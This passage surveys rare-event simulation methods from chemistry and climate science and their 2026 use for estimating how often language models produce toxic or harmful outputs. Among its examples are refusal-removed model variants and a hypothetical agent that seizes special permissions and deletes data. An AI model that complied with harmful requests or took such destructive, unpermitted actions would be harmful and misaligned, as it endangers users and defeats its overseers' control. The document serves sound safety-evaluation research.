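Glenn Torrie and John Valleau's umbrella sampling (1977) is importance sampling along a reaction coordinate. They added an artificial energy to the simulation to make unlikely values of the coordinate common, then corrected the results for its effect. According to *The dawn of alchemical free-energy methods in biomolecular simulations* (2025), they tested the method on simple model fluids, including under conditions near the gas-liquid boundary, where conventional methods struggled.

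The usual procedure today has four steps:

1. Divide the range of the coordinate s between A and B into overlapping windows.
2. For each window i, add an energy wᵢ(s) that acts like a spring and holds s near the window's centre. Run a separate simulation with each spring.
3. Record how often each value of s occurs in the window, and multiply by e^(wᵢ(s)/(k_B·T)) to remove the effect of the spring. This gives the shape of P(s) in that window, up to an unknown constant.
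4. Choose the constants so that neighbouring windows agree where they overlap.

Suppose the barrier is 20 k_B·T high, so that the top is e²⁰, or about 500 million, times less likely than the bottom. If ten windows each cover a rise of 2 k_B·T, the top of each is about seven times less likely than its bottom, and a short run can measure that ratio. Multiplying the ten ratios gives the ratio for the whole barrier.

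Matching neighbours one pair at a time wastes data, so most people use the weighted histogram analysis method, which combines all the windows at once. In the form that *DNA nanotechnology* (2014) gives, with slightly different symbols,

P(s) ∝ Σᵢ cᵢ(s) / Σᵢ nᵢ·e^((Fᵢ − wᵢ(s))/(k_B·T))

where cᵢ(s) is the number of times window i visited s, nᵢ is the total number of samples in that window, and Fᵢ is its unknown constant. Each constant depends in turn on P, through e^(−Fᵢ/(k_B·T)) = Σₛ P(s)·e^(−wᵢ(s)/(k_B·T)). The computer starts from a guess and alternates between the two equations until the values stop changing.

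Torrie and Valleau recognised that choosing the artificial energy was the difficult part. *A brief history of the introduction of generalized ensembles* (2016) quotes them on the "lack of a direct and straightforward way of determining the weighting function". Using several windows makes the choice easier, because each spring only has to work within its own window, but someone still has to choose s.

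Umbrella sampling also doesn't give a rate. It measures how often the molecule is at the top of the barrier, but a molecule there may fall back into A. Transition state theory, the standard approximation in chemistry, doesn't account for this, so it overestimates the rate. One can correct the estimate by starting many runs from the top and seeing where they go. But with a poor coordinate, nearly all of those runs belong to paths that begin and end in the same valley, as *Dynamical Rare event simulation techniques for equilibrium and non-equilibrium systems* (2011) explains, and measuring the correction can take an enormous number of runs.

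### Transition path sampling

David Chandler and colleagues developed transition path sampling to avoid needing a reaction coordinate. The user has to define only A, B and the rules by which the molecule moves. The method then takes a random walk through complete trajectories from A to B:

1. Begin with any trajectory that connects A to B, even an unlikely one.
2. Pick a random moment along it, called the shooting point, and change the atoms' velocities slightly.
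3. Simulate forwards and backwards in time from that point, and join the two halves into a new trajectory.
4. If the new trajectory does not connect A to B, reject it and count the old one again. If it does connect them, accept it with a probability that keeps the sampling correct. When every moment is equally likely to be the shooting point, that probability is the old trajectory's length divided by the new one's, or 1 if the new one is shorter.

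Most trajectories near the barrier top are short, so the computer no longer has to simulate the wait in A. *Precision shooting* (2008) stresses that the method leaves the molecule's natural dynamics unchanged, but describes a difficulty with long transitions. Small differences in velocity grow quickly, so a new trajectory stays close to the old one only if the change in velocity is tiny. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent a change smaller than about one part in 10¹⁵, so a shot with such a change retraces the old trajectory.

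Transition path sampling draws from the ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling once it has run long enough that its samples no longer depend on the first trajectory. Every draw then has the same weight, p, which is the unknown probability of the event. The trajectories therefore show how the event happens but not how probable it is, and getting a rate takes a further calculation.

### Splitting

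Splitting also keeps the natural dynamics, and it does produce a probability. It goes back to 1951 work by Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris on particles passing through matter. Kahn and Mann credit the idea to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. When a particle enters an interesting region, such as the far side of a radiation shield, the method replaces it with n copies that move independently, each with 1/n of the original weight. In an uninteresting region, a step called Russian roulette removes the particle with some probability and, if it survives, increases its weight to compensate.

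Suppose a shield has nine layers and a particle that reaches any layer has one chance in ten of getting through it. The chance of getting through all nine is 10⁻⁹. We send N particles into the first layer and record the fraction that get through, then copy the survivors to make N particles again, send those into the second layer, and so on. The product of the nine fractions estimates the chance of getting through the whole shield.

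The squared relative error of each fraction is 0.9/(0.1·N) = 9/N, by the formula for plain sampling. If the fractions are independent, the squared relative error of their product is about the sum of these, 81/N. A relative error of 10% requires 81/N = 0.01, so N = 8,100. That makes 72,900 short runs in total, while plain sampling would need about 10¹¹ complete runs.

Assuming independence is optimistic here. Of 8,100 particles entering a layer, about 810 get through, and the next 8,100 are copies of those. Suppose only one in 100 arrivals at the fifth layer has enough energy to have a real chance of getting through the remaining layers. The 810 arrivals will include about eight of these, give or take three, and this variation alone adds a relative error of 35%. Making more copies of the same 810 would not reduce it. If only one arrival in 100,000 had enough energy, most attempts would include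 none, and the estimate would be far too low.

Particles at the same depth have very different committors, so it matters which ones happen to arrive. Levels of equal committor are best because they avoid this problem.

### Weighted ensembles and adaptive levels

Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim adapted splitting to molecules in 1996 as the weighted ensemble method. The method divides the range of the progress measure into bins and simulates many copies of the molecule, whose weights add up to 1. After each short interval, it clones copies in bins that have too few and merges copies in bins that have too many.

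A clone takes an equal share of its parent's weight. When two copies merge, one survives with their combined weight, and each copy's chance of surviving is proportional to its weight. For example, if the weights are 0.03 and 0.01, the first copy survives three times out of four with a weight of 0.04. Its average weight after the merger is ¾ × 0.04 = 0.03, the same as before. *Markov State Models with Weighted Ensemble Simulation* emphasises that this random choice keeps the expected flow of probability correct.

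The method works on very large systems. *AI-driven multiscale simulations illuminate mechanisms of SARS-CoV-2 spike dynamics* describes using it to simulate the opening of the coronavirus's spike protein in a model with about 500,000 atoms. *Lessons Learned from a Ligand-Unbinding Stress Test for Weighted Ensemble Simulations* applies it to a small molecule that normally stays attached to a protein for seconds. The best version of the method produced a first detachment after a total of only 2.0 microseconds of simulated time across all copies. One detachment is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and according to the study, careless merging can remove the unusual copies that were about to escape. Researchers have also tried weighted ensembles on language models (2026).

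Adaptive multilevel splitting removes the need to choose levels in advance. In the version that Cérou and colleagues analyse, it works as follows:

1. Run N trajectories from just outside A until each one returns to A or reaches B. Record the highest value of the progress measure along each.
2. Delete the trajectory with the lowest such value.
3. Choose another trajectory at random, copy it up to the moment when it first passes that value, and simulate a new continuation from there.
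4. Repeat the last two steps until every trajectory reaches B. After J replacements, the estimate is (1 − 1/N)^J.

When the committor is the progress measure and the number of trajectories N is large, the squared relative error is ln(1/p)/N, the smallest possible for this method. For p = 10⁻⁹, a relative error of 10% requires about 2,100 trajectories and 43,000 replacements.

Cérou and colleagues prove that splitting with even the worst progress measure has at most twice the variance of plain sampling with N runs. Importance sampling has no such limit, and a single run can push its probability estimate far above 1, which cannot happen with splitting. Engineers use subset simulation, a method related to splitting, to estimate the failure probabilities of structures.

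### Guiding the simulation or replacing it

A reaction coordinate is a very coarse description of a molecule, but in all these methods every atom still moves according to the full model. The coordinate affects only which runs the computer continues or how strongly a spring pulls on them. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, prove that the splitting estimate is correct on average for any progress measure and any number of trajectories. (Umbrella sampling only converges on the right answer, because it has to estimate the constants.)

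The guarantee depends on handling ties correctly. When time advances in steps, several trajectories can tie for last place. Bréhier and colleagues tried a plausible shortcut that deleted only a fixed number of trajectories, even when more were tied. In a test with a true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the shortcut gave 1.4 × 10⁻¹², nearly 100 times too low.

Chemists also use coarse variables to build coarse-grained models, which replace each group of atoms with a single bead. The forces between beads are approximate, and if they make a barrier 2 k_B·T too high, the estimated rate will be about seven times too low however long the simulation runs. A coarse-grained model is therefore a trusted approximation, whereas splitting and umbrella sampling are guided simulations.

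Researchers can start with a model that takes little compute and then use the full one. *Rectifying AI-generated protein structure ensembles for equilibrium using physics-based computations* begins with protein structures from an AI model, which may appear in the wrong proportions. It then runs weighted ensemble simulations of the atoms, starting from those structures, and uses the results to correct the proportions. The AI model's errors matter less because it supplies the starting points rather than the final answer.

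### Heat waves that nobody could wait for

Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet (2017), in *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models*, used a form of splitting to estimate how often the average temperature over Western Europe would stay far above normal for 90 days. Their climate model, Plasim, has about 100,000 variables. In a 1,000-year run without splitting, only one 90-day period was more than 2°C above normal.

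The researchers ran 512 trajectories of 128 days each. Every eight days, they gave each trajectory a score of e^(kA), where k is a constant and A is the European temperature anomaly accumulated over those eight days. They copied trajectories in proportion to their scores and deleted the coolest ones, keeping the total at 512. The surviving trajectories follow the original distribution, exponentially tilted by the total anomaly, so the correction is the same as for a biased coin. Plasim is deterministic, so the researchers very slightly changed each copy's pressure field to make the copies diverge.

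One such experiment simulates 182 years of weather in total. The most strongly tilted experiment produced several hundred heat waves above 2°C. Six experiments together took about as much computation as the 1,000-year plain run, and combining them gave estimates of return times (the average wait between events) of up to one to ten million years. In the model, extreme heat in Europe also tends to coincide with unusual warmth in North America and Southeast Asia and with cold over Russia and Greenland.

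The plain run could confirm the estimates only for return times between about 10 and 300 years, so the researchers also tested the method on a random process simple enough for an extremely long plain run. The splitting estimates agreed with that run to within about 10%, even for return times around 100 times longer than the time simulated with splitting.

Splitting suits a 90-day heat wave because the heat builds up over many weeks, and the temperature so far is a good guide to the final average. An event that happened all at once would show no earlier progress to select on. The study also involves both uses of coarse variables. European temperature only guided the simulation, but Plasim itself replaces the real atmosphere, and the researchers ran it in a permanent mid-July with no nights or seasons. More trajectories would reduce the sampling error but would not make Plasim a more accurate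 model of the European climate.

### A slow variable that the coordinate leaves out

Suppose a molecule folds much more easily if one part of it twists first. A chemist chooses a coordinate that measures the folding but not the twist. At the top of the folding barrier, the twisted form has a free energy 10 k_B·T lower than the untwisted one. But twisting takes about a microsecond, and each umbrella sampling window runs for ten nanoseconds.

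If every window starts from the untwisted form, about 99% will never twist. Results from overlapping windows will match and the statistical errors will look small, but the estimated barrier will be 10 k_B·T too high, which makes the estimated rate about 22,000 times too low. The springs move the molecule along the folding coordinate but do not speed up the twist. Recombining the windows assumes that each run has sampled everything else the molecule can do at that value of the coordinate, as *Enhanced Sampling in Molecular Dynamics Using Metadynamics, Replica-Exchange, and Temperature-Acceleration* (2014) states explicitly.

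Repeating the calculation from a different start can reveal the problem. If the folded state B is twisted, windows that begin from B will mostly stay twisted and give a lower barrier. The disagreement between the two barriers shows that the progress measure omits a slow variable, though it doesn't identify that variable as the twist.

The committor test is more direct. The chemist collects molecular configurations that the coordinate places at the top of the barrier, starts many short runs from each with random velocities, and calculates the fraction that reach B first. If the coordinate is good, this fraction is close to one half for every configuration. If the coordinate omits the twist, the fraction may be near 1 for twisted configurations and near 0 for untwisted ones, even though the average is still one half.

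This is feasible because the committor is not small near the top. A hundred runs are enough to measure a value of one half to within about 0.05, but a committor of 10⁻⁹ deep inside A would be as hard to measure as the original event. *Learning reaction coordinates via cross-entropy minimization* (2020) used 100 runs of one picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds) from each of 2,000 configurations of alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that chemists often use to test methods.

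With splitting, it helps to compare different progress measures, since all of them should give the same answer on average. Bréhier and colleagues did this for a particle that can move between two valleys through an upper or a lower channel. They repeated the whole procedure six million times for each measure, with 100 trajectories each time. At the lowest temperature in their main comparison, they found:

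| Progress measure | Average of all estimates | Average without the 100 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from A | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Horizontal position | 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Closeness to B | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

When progress was measured by closeness to B, 100 of the six million estimates accounted for 90% of the average. Someone who repeated the procedure only a thousand times would probably miss all 100 and get an answer several times too low, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Measuring progress by distance from A gives much less erratic estimates, so comparing the measures would expose the problem. At a still lower temperature, the confidence intervals did not overlap even after six million repetitions.

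*Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (Rolland and Simonnet, 2014) likewise found that the variance can peak sharply with a poor progress measure and that the peak disappears when the committor is used instead. None of these checks can reveal a route that no run has come near, and neither can the weights in importance sampling.

### Learning the committor

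A chemist who cannot think of a good coordinate can try to learn one from data. *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an early study by Ma and Dinner, who trained a neural network to predict measured committor values from distances and angles within a molecule. Getting the training data is difficult because learning a useful committor requires examples from the barrier region, which is the region the committor is supposed to help chemists reach.

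Recent methods get around this by alternating between learning and sampling. In *Approximating committor functions*, Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026) first train a small network on short runs near A and B. They use the network's rough estimate of the committor as the progress measure for adaptive splitting, add the resulting trajectories to the training data, and train again.

Pigeon and colleagues tested the procedure on a particle in a two-dimensional landscape where the route from A to B is Z-shaped. Progress along the straight line from A to B is a poor measure because the particle has to double back. With that measure, splitting gave an estimate of (0.3 ± 0.7) × 10⁻⁷ for the probability of reaching B. The learned committor gave (4.4 ± 1.1) × 10⁻⁷ after four rounds of training. A nearly exact committor, which can be computed on a grid in two dimensions, gave (5.6 ± 1.0) × 10⁻⁷. They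 did not attempt a high-dimensional problem.

Other researchers are working on real molecules. *Navigating committor landscape of biomolecules with a general pairwise interaction model* (2026) presents a method that is meant to save users much of the work of choosing variables by hand. *Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning* (2026) uses a learned committor to choose shooting points. If the dynamics have no memory, a shot from a state with committor q connects A to B with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 50% when q is 0.5 and about 2% when q is 0.01.

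The learned committor does not have to be very accurate for these purposes. In *Ceci n'est pas un committor, yet it samples like one*, Trizio, Rossi and Parrinello (2026) simplified the training so that it no longer aims at the exact committor. The simulations still sampled the transitions well, with much less computation.

The network's accuracy would matter much more if someone used its output at the starting state as the answer instead of sampling. The network would be least reliable at that state, where the committor is tiny and almost no training run reaches B. If the network only guides the sampling, it can be wrong in places, and nobody needs to understand how it works, because the weights correct for its mistakes wherever the runs go.

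## Tests of importance sampling and splitting on language models

A language model generates text one random step at a time, much as a simulated molecule moves. The text so far is the state, and a researcher can copy it and continue it in many ways. Splitting and path sampling therefore apply as directly as importance sampling does.

These methods may be inefficient on text. Tilting works well when someone can list the main routes to the event, but a model can word the same harmful statement in too many ways to list. Splitting works well when some measurable quantity tracks progress towards the event, but a text can look harmless until its last sentence.

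### Five studies and their reference values

Researchers tested these methods on language models in at least five studies in 2026. Dorman and colleagues used transition path sampling, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* applies a form of splitting. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues trained an altered copy of the model to serve as the proposal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues used less safe versions of the model as proposals. In the post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri extrapolated from models in which the failure is common.

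All five estimate the chance of an event on a given prompt, unlike Wu and Hilton, who varied the prompt. None of them measures how often users send such prompts. The studies also differ greatly in how rare an event they could check independently:

| Study | Lowest probability with an independent check | Reported gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Dorman and colleagues | about 10⁻⁶, by plain sampling | much narrower error ranges in the tail |
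| *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* | about 10⁻⁵, by plain sampling | about 2 times on the prompt discussed below |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, from token probabilities | over 800 times, including training |
| Angell and colleagues | about 10⁻⁴, by plain sampling | 10 to 20 times |
| Pernice and Aranguri | about 10⁻⁵, by plain sampling | up to 30 times, for ranking prompts |

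Yang and colleagues could check much rarer events because they chose events whose probabilities are easy to estimate. In most of their tests, the event is that a particular token appears in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. To get a reference value, they ran the original model normally and recorded the probability it gave the token at each position before the token had appeared. They added up these probabilities for each text and averaged the sums over many texts. The expected value of this average is exactly the probability that the token appears at least once.

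Every text contributes to this average, whether or not the token appears in it. About a million texts were enough to measure a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ to within about 1.3%, whereas counting occurrences in the same texts would almost certainly have given zero. The reference calculation estimates the probabilities of these events so well that importance sampling is unnecessary. The events are still useful as test cases because each competing method based its final estimate only on whether the token had appeared, and for most other events it would likewise have to rely on whether the event occurred. The reference calculation can't be used for an event that a judge can recognise only from the whole text.

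### Path sampling and unreadable stories

Dorman and colleagues studied TinyStories-8M, a model with eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Given a fixed opening, it wrote completions of 100 tokens. They asked how often the result would be very hard to read according to the automated readability index, which is

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

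An index of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. The study also covered completions that the model gives an unusually high or low probability.

They tilted the distribution of complete texts by e^(k × index) and sampled from it with a random walk:

1. Start with any completion.
2. Cut it at a random position and let the model write a new ending.
3. If the index has risen, keep the new text. If it has fallen by d, keep the new text with probability e^(−kd), and otherwise go back to the old text and count it again.

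The model's own probabilities cancel out of the rule in the last step. The model samples the new ending from the original distribution, so the rule only has to correct for the tilt. The method can therefore work through an ordinary commercial interface, without access to the weights.

They used ten strengths of tilt in each direction, increasing the strength in stages. They combined all the samples with 200,000 plain completions, using a method closely related to the weighted histogram method. Each step rewrites half the text on average, so the procedure generated about 400 million tokens. For comparison, they generated 4.2 million plain completions, which took about the same number of tokens.

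Path sampling estimated densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could reach, with much narrower error ranges in the tails. The distributions were strongly non-Gaussian, so a Gaussian fitted to typical stories would have misjudged the tails.

The estimates for the rarest events are less certain. Doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly their full value, and Dorman and colleagues conclude only that they are probably of the right order of magnitude. There was also no independent reference value to check them against.

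Many of the texts in the tail consisted largely of one syllable repeated dozens of times, which the index counts as a single very long word, so a high index did not indicate sophisticated prose. For example, 60 four-letter words in six sentences have an index of about 2. Replacing 30 of those words and three of the sentences with one 120-letter string raises the index to about 20. The model gave some of these texts a fairly high probability because, after many repetitions of a syllable, another repetition is likely.

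Few people would have listed repetitive text in advance as a way to reach a high index, and the sampler found it without being directed to it. The result also shows the danger of defining an event by a numerical score. Repetitive texts correctly count towards the probability of a high index, but that probability would mislead someone worried about children meeting difficult prose. A harmfulness score could similarly be high for harmless text, and an estimate of its tail probability would include that text.

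The readability index changes gradually as a text changes, but many harmful properties are absent from almost every text. A score for such a property would be zero nearly everywhere, so tilting by it would not guide the random walk. Dorman and colleagues say that these cases require a smoothly varying proxy that correlates well with the property, perhaps from a domain expert or a model trained to score text. Building one requires some understanding of how the property arises.

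### Progress measures for unfinished text

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* tests several possible progress measures on the same task. The researchers used TinyStories-33M, a larger model of the same kind, and a classifier that scores text for toxicity. The rare event was a 20-token continuation of a particular story scoring above a toxicity threshold.

Each run of the method kept 14,336 partial texts. After every four tokens, it sorted them into groups, gave each group about the same number of places, and filled those places with copies of texts from that group. A text's chance of being copied was proportional to its weight, and the copies shared the group's total weight equally. As with molecules, this keeps the estimate correct on average however the texts are grouped.

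The grouping still has a large effect on precision. The researchers tried random groups, groups based on the toxicity score of the partial text, and groups of texts with similar activations. With activations, they switched to the toxicity score after eight tokens, because a score for a very short text shows how toxic it is already rather than where it is heading. Over 40 runs each, with a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, they found:

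| Grouping | Error of the average | Spread of single runs | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73% | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score only | 50% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Activations, layer 3, latest token | 4% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 |
| Activations, layers 3 and 4, latest token | 1% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.02 |
| Activations, layer 4, average over tokens | 4% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |

The errors of the averages are only weak evidence in favor of activations. The reference value comes from about 13 toxic texts among 1,048,576, so it is uncertain by about 28%. Even for the best grouping, the spread implies that an average over 40 runs would typically be off by about 25%, so an error of 1% or 4% is partly luck. For random groups, the typical error would be about 90%, so the observed 73% is not unusual.

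The spread of single runs is more informative. Plain sampling with 14,336 texts would have a spread of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. Random groups and groups based on toxicity alone had a larger spread, while groups based on the best activations reduced the variance by about half. Even with the best grouping, the spread of single runs was larger than the probability being estimated.

With the toxicity score as the progress measure, 97% of the final texts were toxic enough to count as the event, but the estimates were less precise than those from plain sampling. Many of the texts were probably copies of a few early successes, like the descendants of the few high-energy particles in the radiation shield. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that a progress measure is good.

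The activations carry some information about where a text is heading, and a standard clustering algorithm could extract part of it without anyone interpreting them. But this shallow understanding gave an improvement of only a factor of two, and it was unreliable from one prompt to another. On a second prompt, groupings that used different layers and switching times had errors from 10% to 209%, and no single choice was best everywhere. Increasing the number of groups from 12 to 16 in the best of these raised its error from 10% to 91%. Some of that variation is noise, but a developer without a reference value would struggle to know which settings to trust.

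The researchers also tested language models with seven and eight billion parameters on harmful requests, using 1,024 responses per run. Many of these events were not very rare; for one request, Llama-3.1-8B had a 2.6% chance of giving a harmful response. The best weighted ensemble's estimates of that chance had a spread of 0.52 percentage points over five runs, while plain sampling would have had a spread of about 0.50. For a rarer response, with a probability of 0.25%, the ensemble's spread was less than half that of plain sampling.

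Whatever the quality of the progress measure, splitting's weighted samples remain valid if someone later broadens the definition of harm, because the original model writes all the text. On another story prompt, lowering the toxicity threshold after the runs had finished raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates from groups based on activations were within about 2% of the new value. Two methods that had built proposals for the original event gave estimates about 60% too low, because those proposals rarely produced the newly included texts.

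### An altered copy of the model as the proposal

Yang and colleagues use an altered copy of the model as their proposal, whereas splitting chooses among texts that the original model writes. The copy's parameters are changed slightly so that it writes the rare texts more often. A text's importance weight is the product, over its tokens, of the original model's probability divided by the copy's, so small errors in the copy's probabilities multiply. If the copy gives each token of a 50-token text a probability 10% too low, the text's weight is about 190 times too high.

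To find a good alteration, they train the copy to increase a *surrogate*, a smooth quantity that should rise as the event becomes more likely, and penalize it for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities. When the event is the appearance of a token, the surrogate is that token's average log probability over all positions. Without the penalty, training tends to concentrate on a few easy texts that contain the token and neglect the texts in which the original model would naturally use it. The procedure strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven and relaxes it when they are more even than necessary.

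Yang and colleagues tested this on 319 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method, including training, used on average less than 1/800 of the computation that plain sampling would need for the same accuracy. For ten-token texts on GPT-2, plain sampling would take more than four days on one processor to estimate the probability within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts, whereas training the copy and sampling from it took about four minutes.

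The remaining errors are large by ordinary standards. With 128 texts per estimate, on GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the 95th percentile of the error was 1.17 orders of magnitude, so about one estimate in 20 was wrong by more than a factor of 15. Such estimates could still be very useful for deciding whether a risk is nearer 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹.

Most of this error comes from uneven weights rather than from too few occurrences. If r is the share of the proposal's texts in which the event occurs, then

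squared relative error = [(1 − r) + D]/(N·r)

where D measures how unevenly the proposal covers the event and is zero when all the texts in the event have equal weights. In five examples that they list, r was between 0.17 and 0.62. With r = 0.3, N = 128 and equal weights, the relative error would be only 13%. So the altered copies produced the rare token often enough, but in the wrong proportions across the different contexts where it can appear.

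Events with several parts were harder to estimate. When the event was that three words appeared in a fixed order, the largest gain over plain sampling, including training, was about 35 times. When the words could appear in any order, it was 11 times, and the method needed about 4,100 texts to estimate an event of probability 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ to within a factor of ten. The fixed-order version needed about 1,200 texts for an event one-third as likely. When any order is allowed, the proposal has to cover six orders instead of one. Plain sampling was more efficient for the more common events of this kind because it required no training.

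The surrogate has to be available before anyone has seen the event, and Yang and colleagues argue that it is safer for it to be too broad than too narrow. Suppose the event is that an AI agent obtains special permissions and then deletes important data. A surrogate that rewards any deletion command will produce many attempts that fail for lack of permission, which wastes samples but does little other harm. If the surrogate recognises only one of several deletion commands, the proposal may undersample the others, and the estimate can be far too low. Knowing a condition that every instance of the event must satisfy is therefore safer than knowing a few instances in detail. In preliminary tests, though, accuracy fell when the surrogate was either broader or narrower than the event.

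### Sudden and gradual events

Yang and colleagues ran path sampling on five of their single-token events, giving it more computation than their own method used. For the most common event, it estimated 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ when the true probability was 6.2 × 10⁻⁴. For an event of probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, it estimated 7.4 × 10⁻⁶. For the three rarer events, with probabilities from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, it never produced the token. The altered copies produced all five tokens frequently, and their estimates were all within a factor of two of the true probabilities.

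How each method generates new text probably explains much of this. In path sampling and splitting, the original model generates every token. Both methods work by finding partial texts from which the event is much more likely, then continuing from those. But if the event is the appearance of a token that has a tiny probability after nearly every partial text, there may be no such partial text to find. The committor stays small until the token appears, then jumps to 1. An altered model can raise the probability of the token directly.

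The numbers fit this explanation. For the event of probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, path sampling made the token about six times more common, while the altered copy made it about 15,000 times more common. Yang and colleagues also tried repeatedly copying the most promising partial texts, which was slightly less efficient on average than plain sampling.

The comparison was not entirely fair to path sampling. It used one schedule of tilts for every event, without adjusting it, and the strongest tilt was modest. If the token was ten times more likely at every position of one text than of another, the strongest tilt favoured the first text by only a factor of ten. Stronger tilts might have done better on some of the events, but the original model would still have had to write the token at least once.

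Single tokens are also unusually sudden events. Readability changes over a whole text, as heat builds up during a 90-day heat wave, so Dorman and colleagues could move towards the tail in small steps. Harmful outputs could be gradual or sudden. A model might drift into encouraging a delusion, or it might issue one destructive command in the middle of routine work. Splitting can select runs that have begun to drift, but it may have nothing to select on before a sudden command.

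### Whether classical tilts carry over to text

Yang and colleagues argue that the low-dimensional tilts of classical importance sampling are difficult to construct for language models. A ten-token text from GPT-2 can be any of about 10⁴⁷ sequences. The proposal distribution has to change the next-token probabilities in a coordinated way after every possible beginning, and mistakes multiply along the text. Dorman and colleagues are more optimistic. They say the theory applies to models of any size, and that even for a large commercial model the number of tokens needed would be modest compared with normal use.

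Both can be right, because one claim is about validity and the other about efficiency. Exponential tilting of complete texts is well defined for any language model. The difficulty appears when we try to generate a tilted text one token at a time. For a score φ, let h(text) be the average of e^(kφ) over all the ways the model might complete a partial text. If P is the original model's probability, the tilted probability of the next token is

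P(token | text so far) × h(text with the token)/h(text so far)

For coin tosses, with φ equal to the number of heads, the ratio of the two h values for heads is the same on every toss, so a single biased coin is enough. For text, the ratio depends on everything written so far, and computing it exactly would require averaging over an enormous number of completions. Dorman and colleagues avoid computing h by using a random walk through complete texts, but the walk must then reach the rare texts within a practical number of steps.

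Experiments with simpler proposals favour the pessimistic view. Yang and colleagues tried adding the same list of numbers to the logits at every step, which changes the relative odds of any two tokens by a constant factor whatever the preceding text. This is the closest equivalent of a biased coin. It gave smaller gains than changing the weights. When they searched for the list with a classical method instead of gradients, the tilt gave no measurable gain over plain sampling on 50-token texts. On ten-token texts, however, the classical search produced substantial gains at some levels of accuracy.

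The optimistic argument about computation also assumes that larger models and more complicated properties won't need many more steps. Dorman and colleagues tested models from one small family on two smooth scores, and they suggest using specially trained models to propose new endings for longer texts, which would bring the two approaches closer together. In the classical examples, a few numbers derived on paper specify a nearly ideal proposal, but that convenience doesn't seem to carry over to text. Simple proposals have given useful gains, but the largest gains so far came from altering the model's weights, and Yang and colleagues found the alterations by training rather than by understanding the routes to the rare event.

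### Learning from a less safe version

Developers often have versions of a model that fail more frequently, which give them another source of knowledge about its failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues use such versions as proposals. They shift the model's activations by an adjustable amount in a direction associated with harmful outputs, then bring the altered model closer to the original to make the importance weights more even. They choose one proposal using a subset of the prompts and apply it to all of them.

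Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In one example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. If the same gain applies there, those 500 samples are equivalent to 5,000 to 10,000 plain ones, in which the event would occur about once or not at all. The estimate would then give only roughly the right order of magnitude. They also used the method to measure how much the risk changes with the wording of the input.

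Yang and colleagues object that the method needs examples of the behaviour, and that obtaining them is itself a rare-event problem. The objection is strongest for new kinds of failure, since less carefully trained models may provide examples of familiar harms.

Pernice and Aranguri also start from a less safe version, but they don't use importance weights. They took Qwen 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, and a version altered so that it rarely refuses requests. They then created a series of intermediate models by mixing the logits:

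mixed logits = α × (original logits) + (1 − α) × (altered logits)

The model is the altered version at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. They measured how often the intermediate models complied with a harmful request. Once the rate was below about 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as α increased. They fitted a line where compliance was common enough to count and extended it to α = 1.

This is a trusted approximation rather than a guided simulation, because nothing corrects the estimate if the line bends. Suppose the rate falls by a factor of 100 between α = 0.4 and α = 0.7. Extending the line gives another factor of 100 between 0.7 and 1, but if the true factor is 1,000, the estimate will be ten times too high. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

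Their test would not have detected such an error if it affected all prompts alike. It used prompts on which the original model had never complied in 100 attempts, and measured how well each method's estimates ranked those on which the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts above the rest. Extrapolation ranked them as well as plain sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer responses. But multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave the ranking unchanged, so the result shows that the method can find the riskier prompts, not that its probabilities are accurate.

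Extrapolation also ranked prompts better than importance sampling in this test. However, importance sampling used the fully altered model as its proposal, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to bring a proposal closer to the original model. The intermediate models could also serve as proposals, since their token probabilities are known. Importance weights would then replace the straight-line assumption that extrapolation relies on.

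Methods that start from a less safe version of a model depend on that version failing in the same ways as the original, only more often. This is plausible when safety training has suppressed a behaviour and the alteration brings it back. It is less plausible for failures with another cause, such as a hidden trigger, because removing refusals might not make them more common.

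## Failure probabilities of structures from a limit state

Most of the methods tested on language models require running the model many times. Structural engineers can often get a failure probability from a few dozen calculations by finding the most likely way for a structure to fail and approximating the conditions around it. They begin with a limit state function g, which takes the uncertain quantities, such as loads and material strengths, and returns a number. The structure fails when g is zero or less, and the boundary where g = 0 is the limit state.

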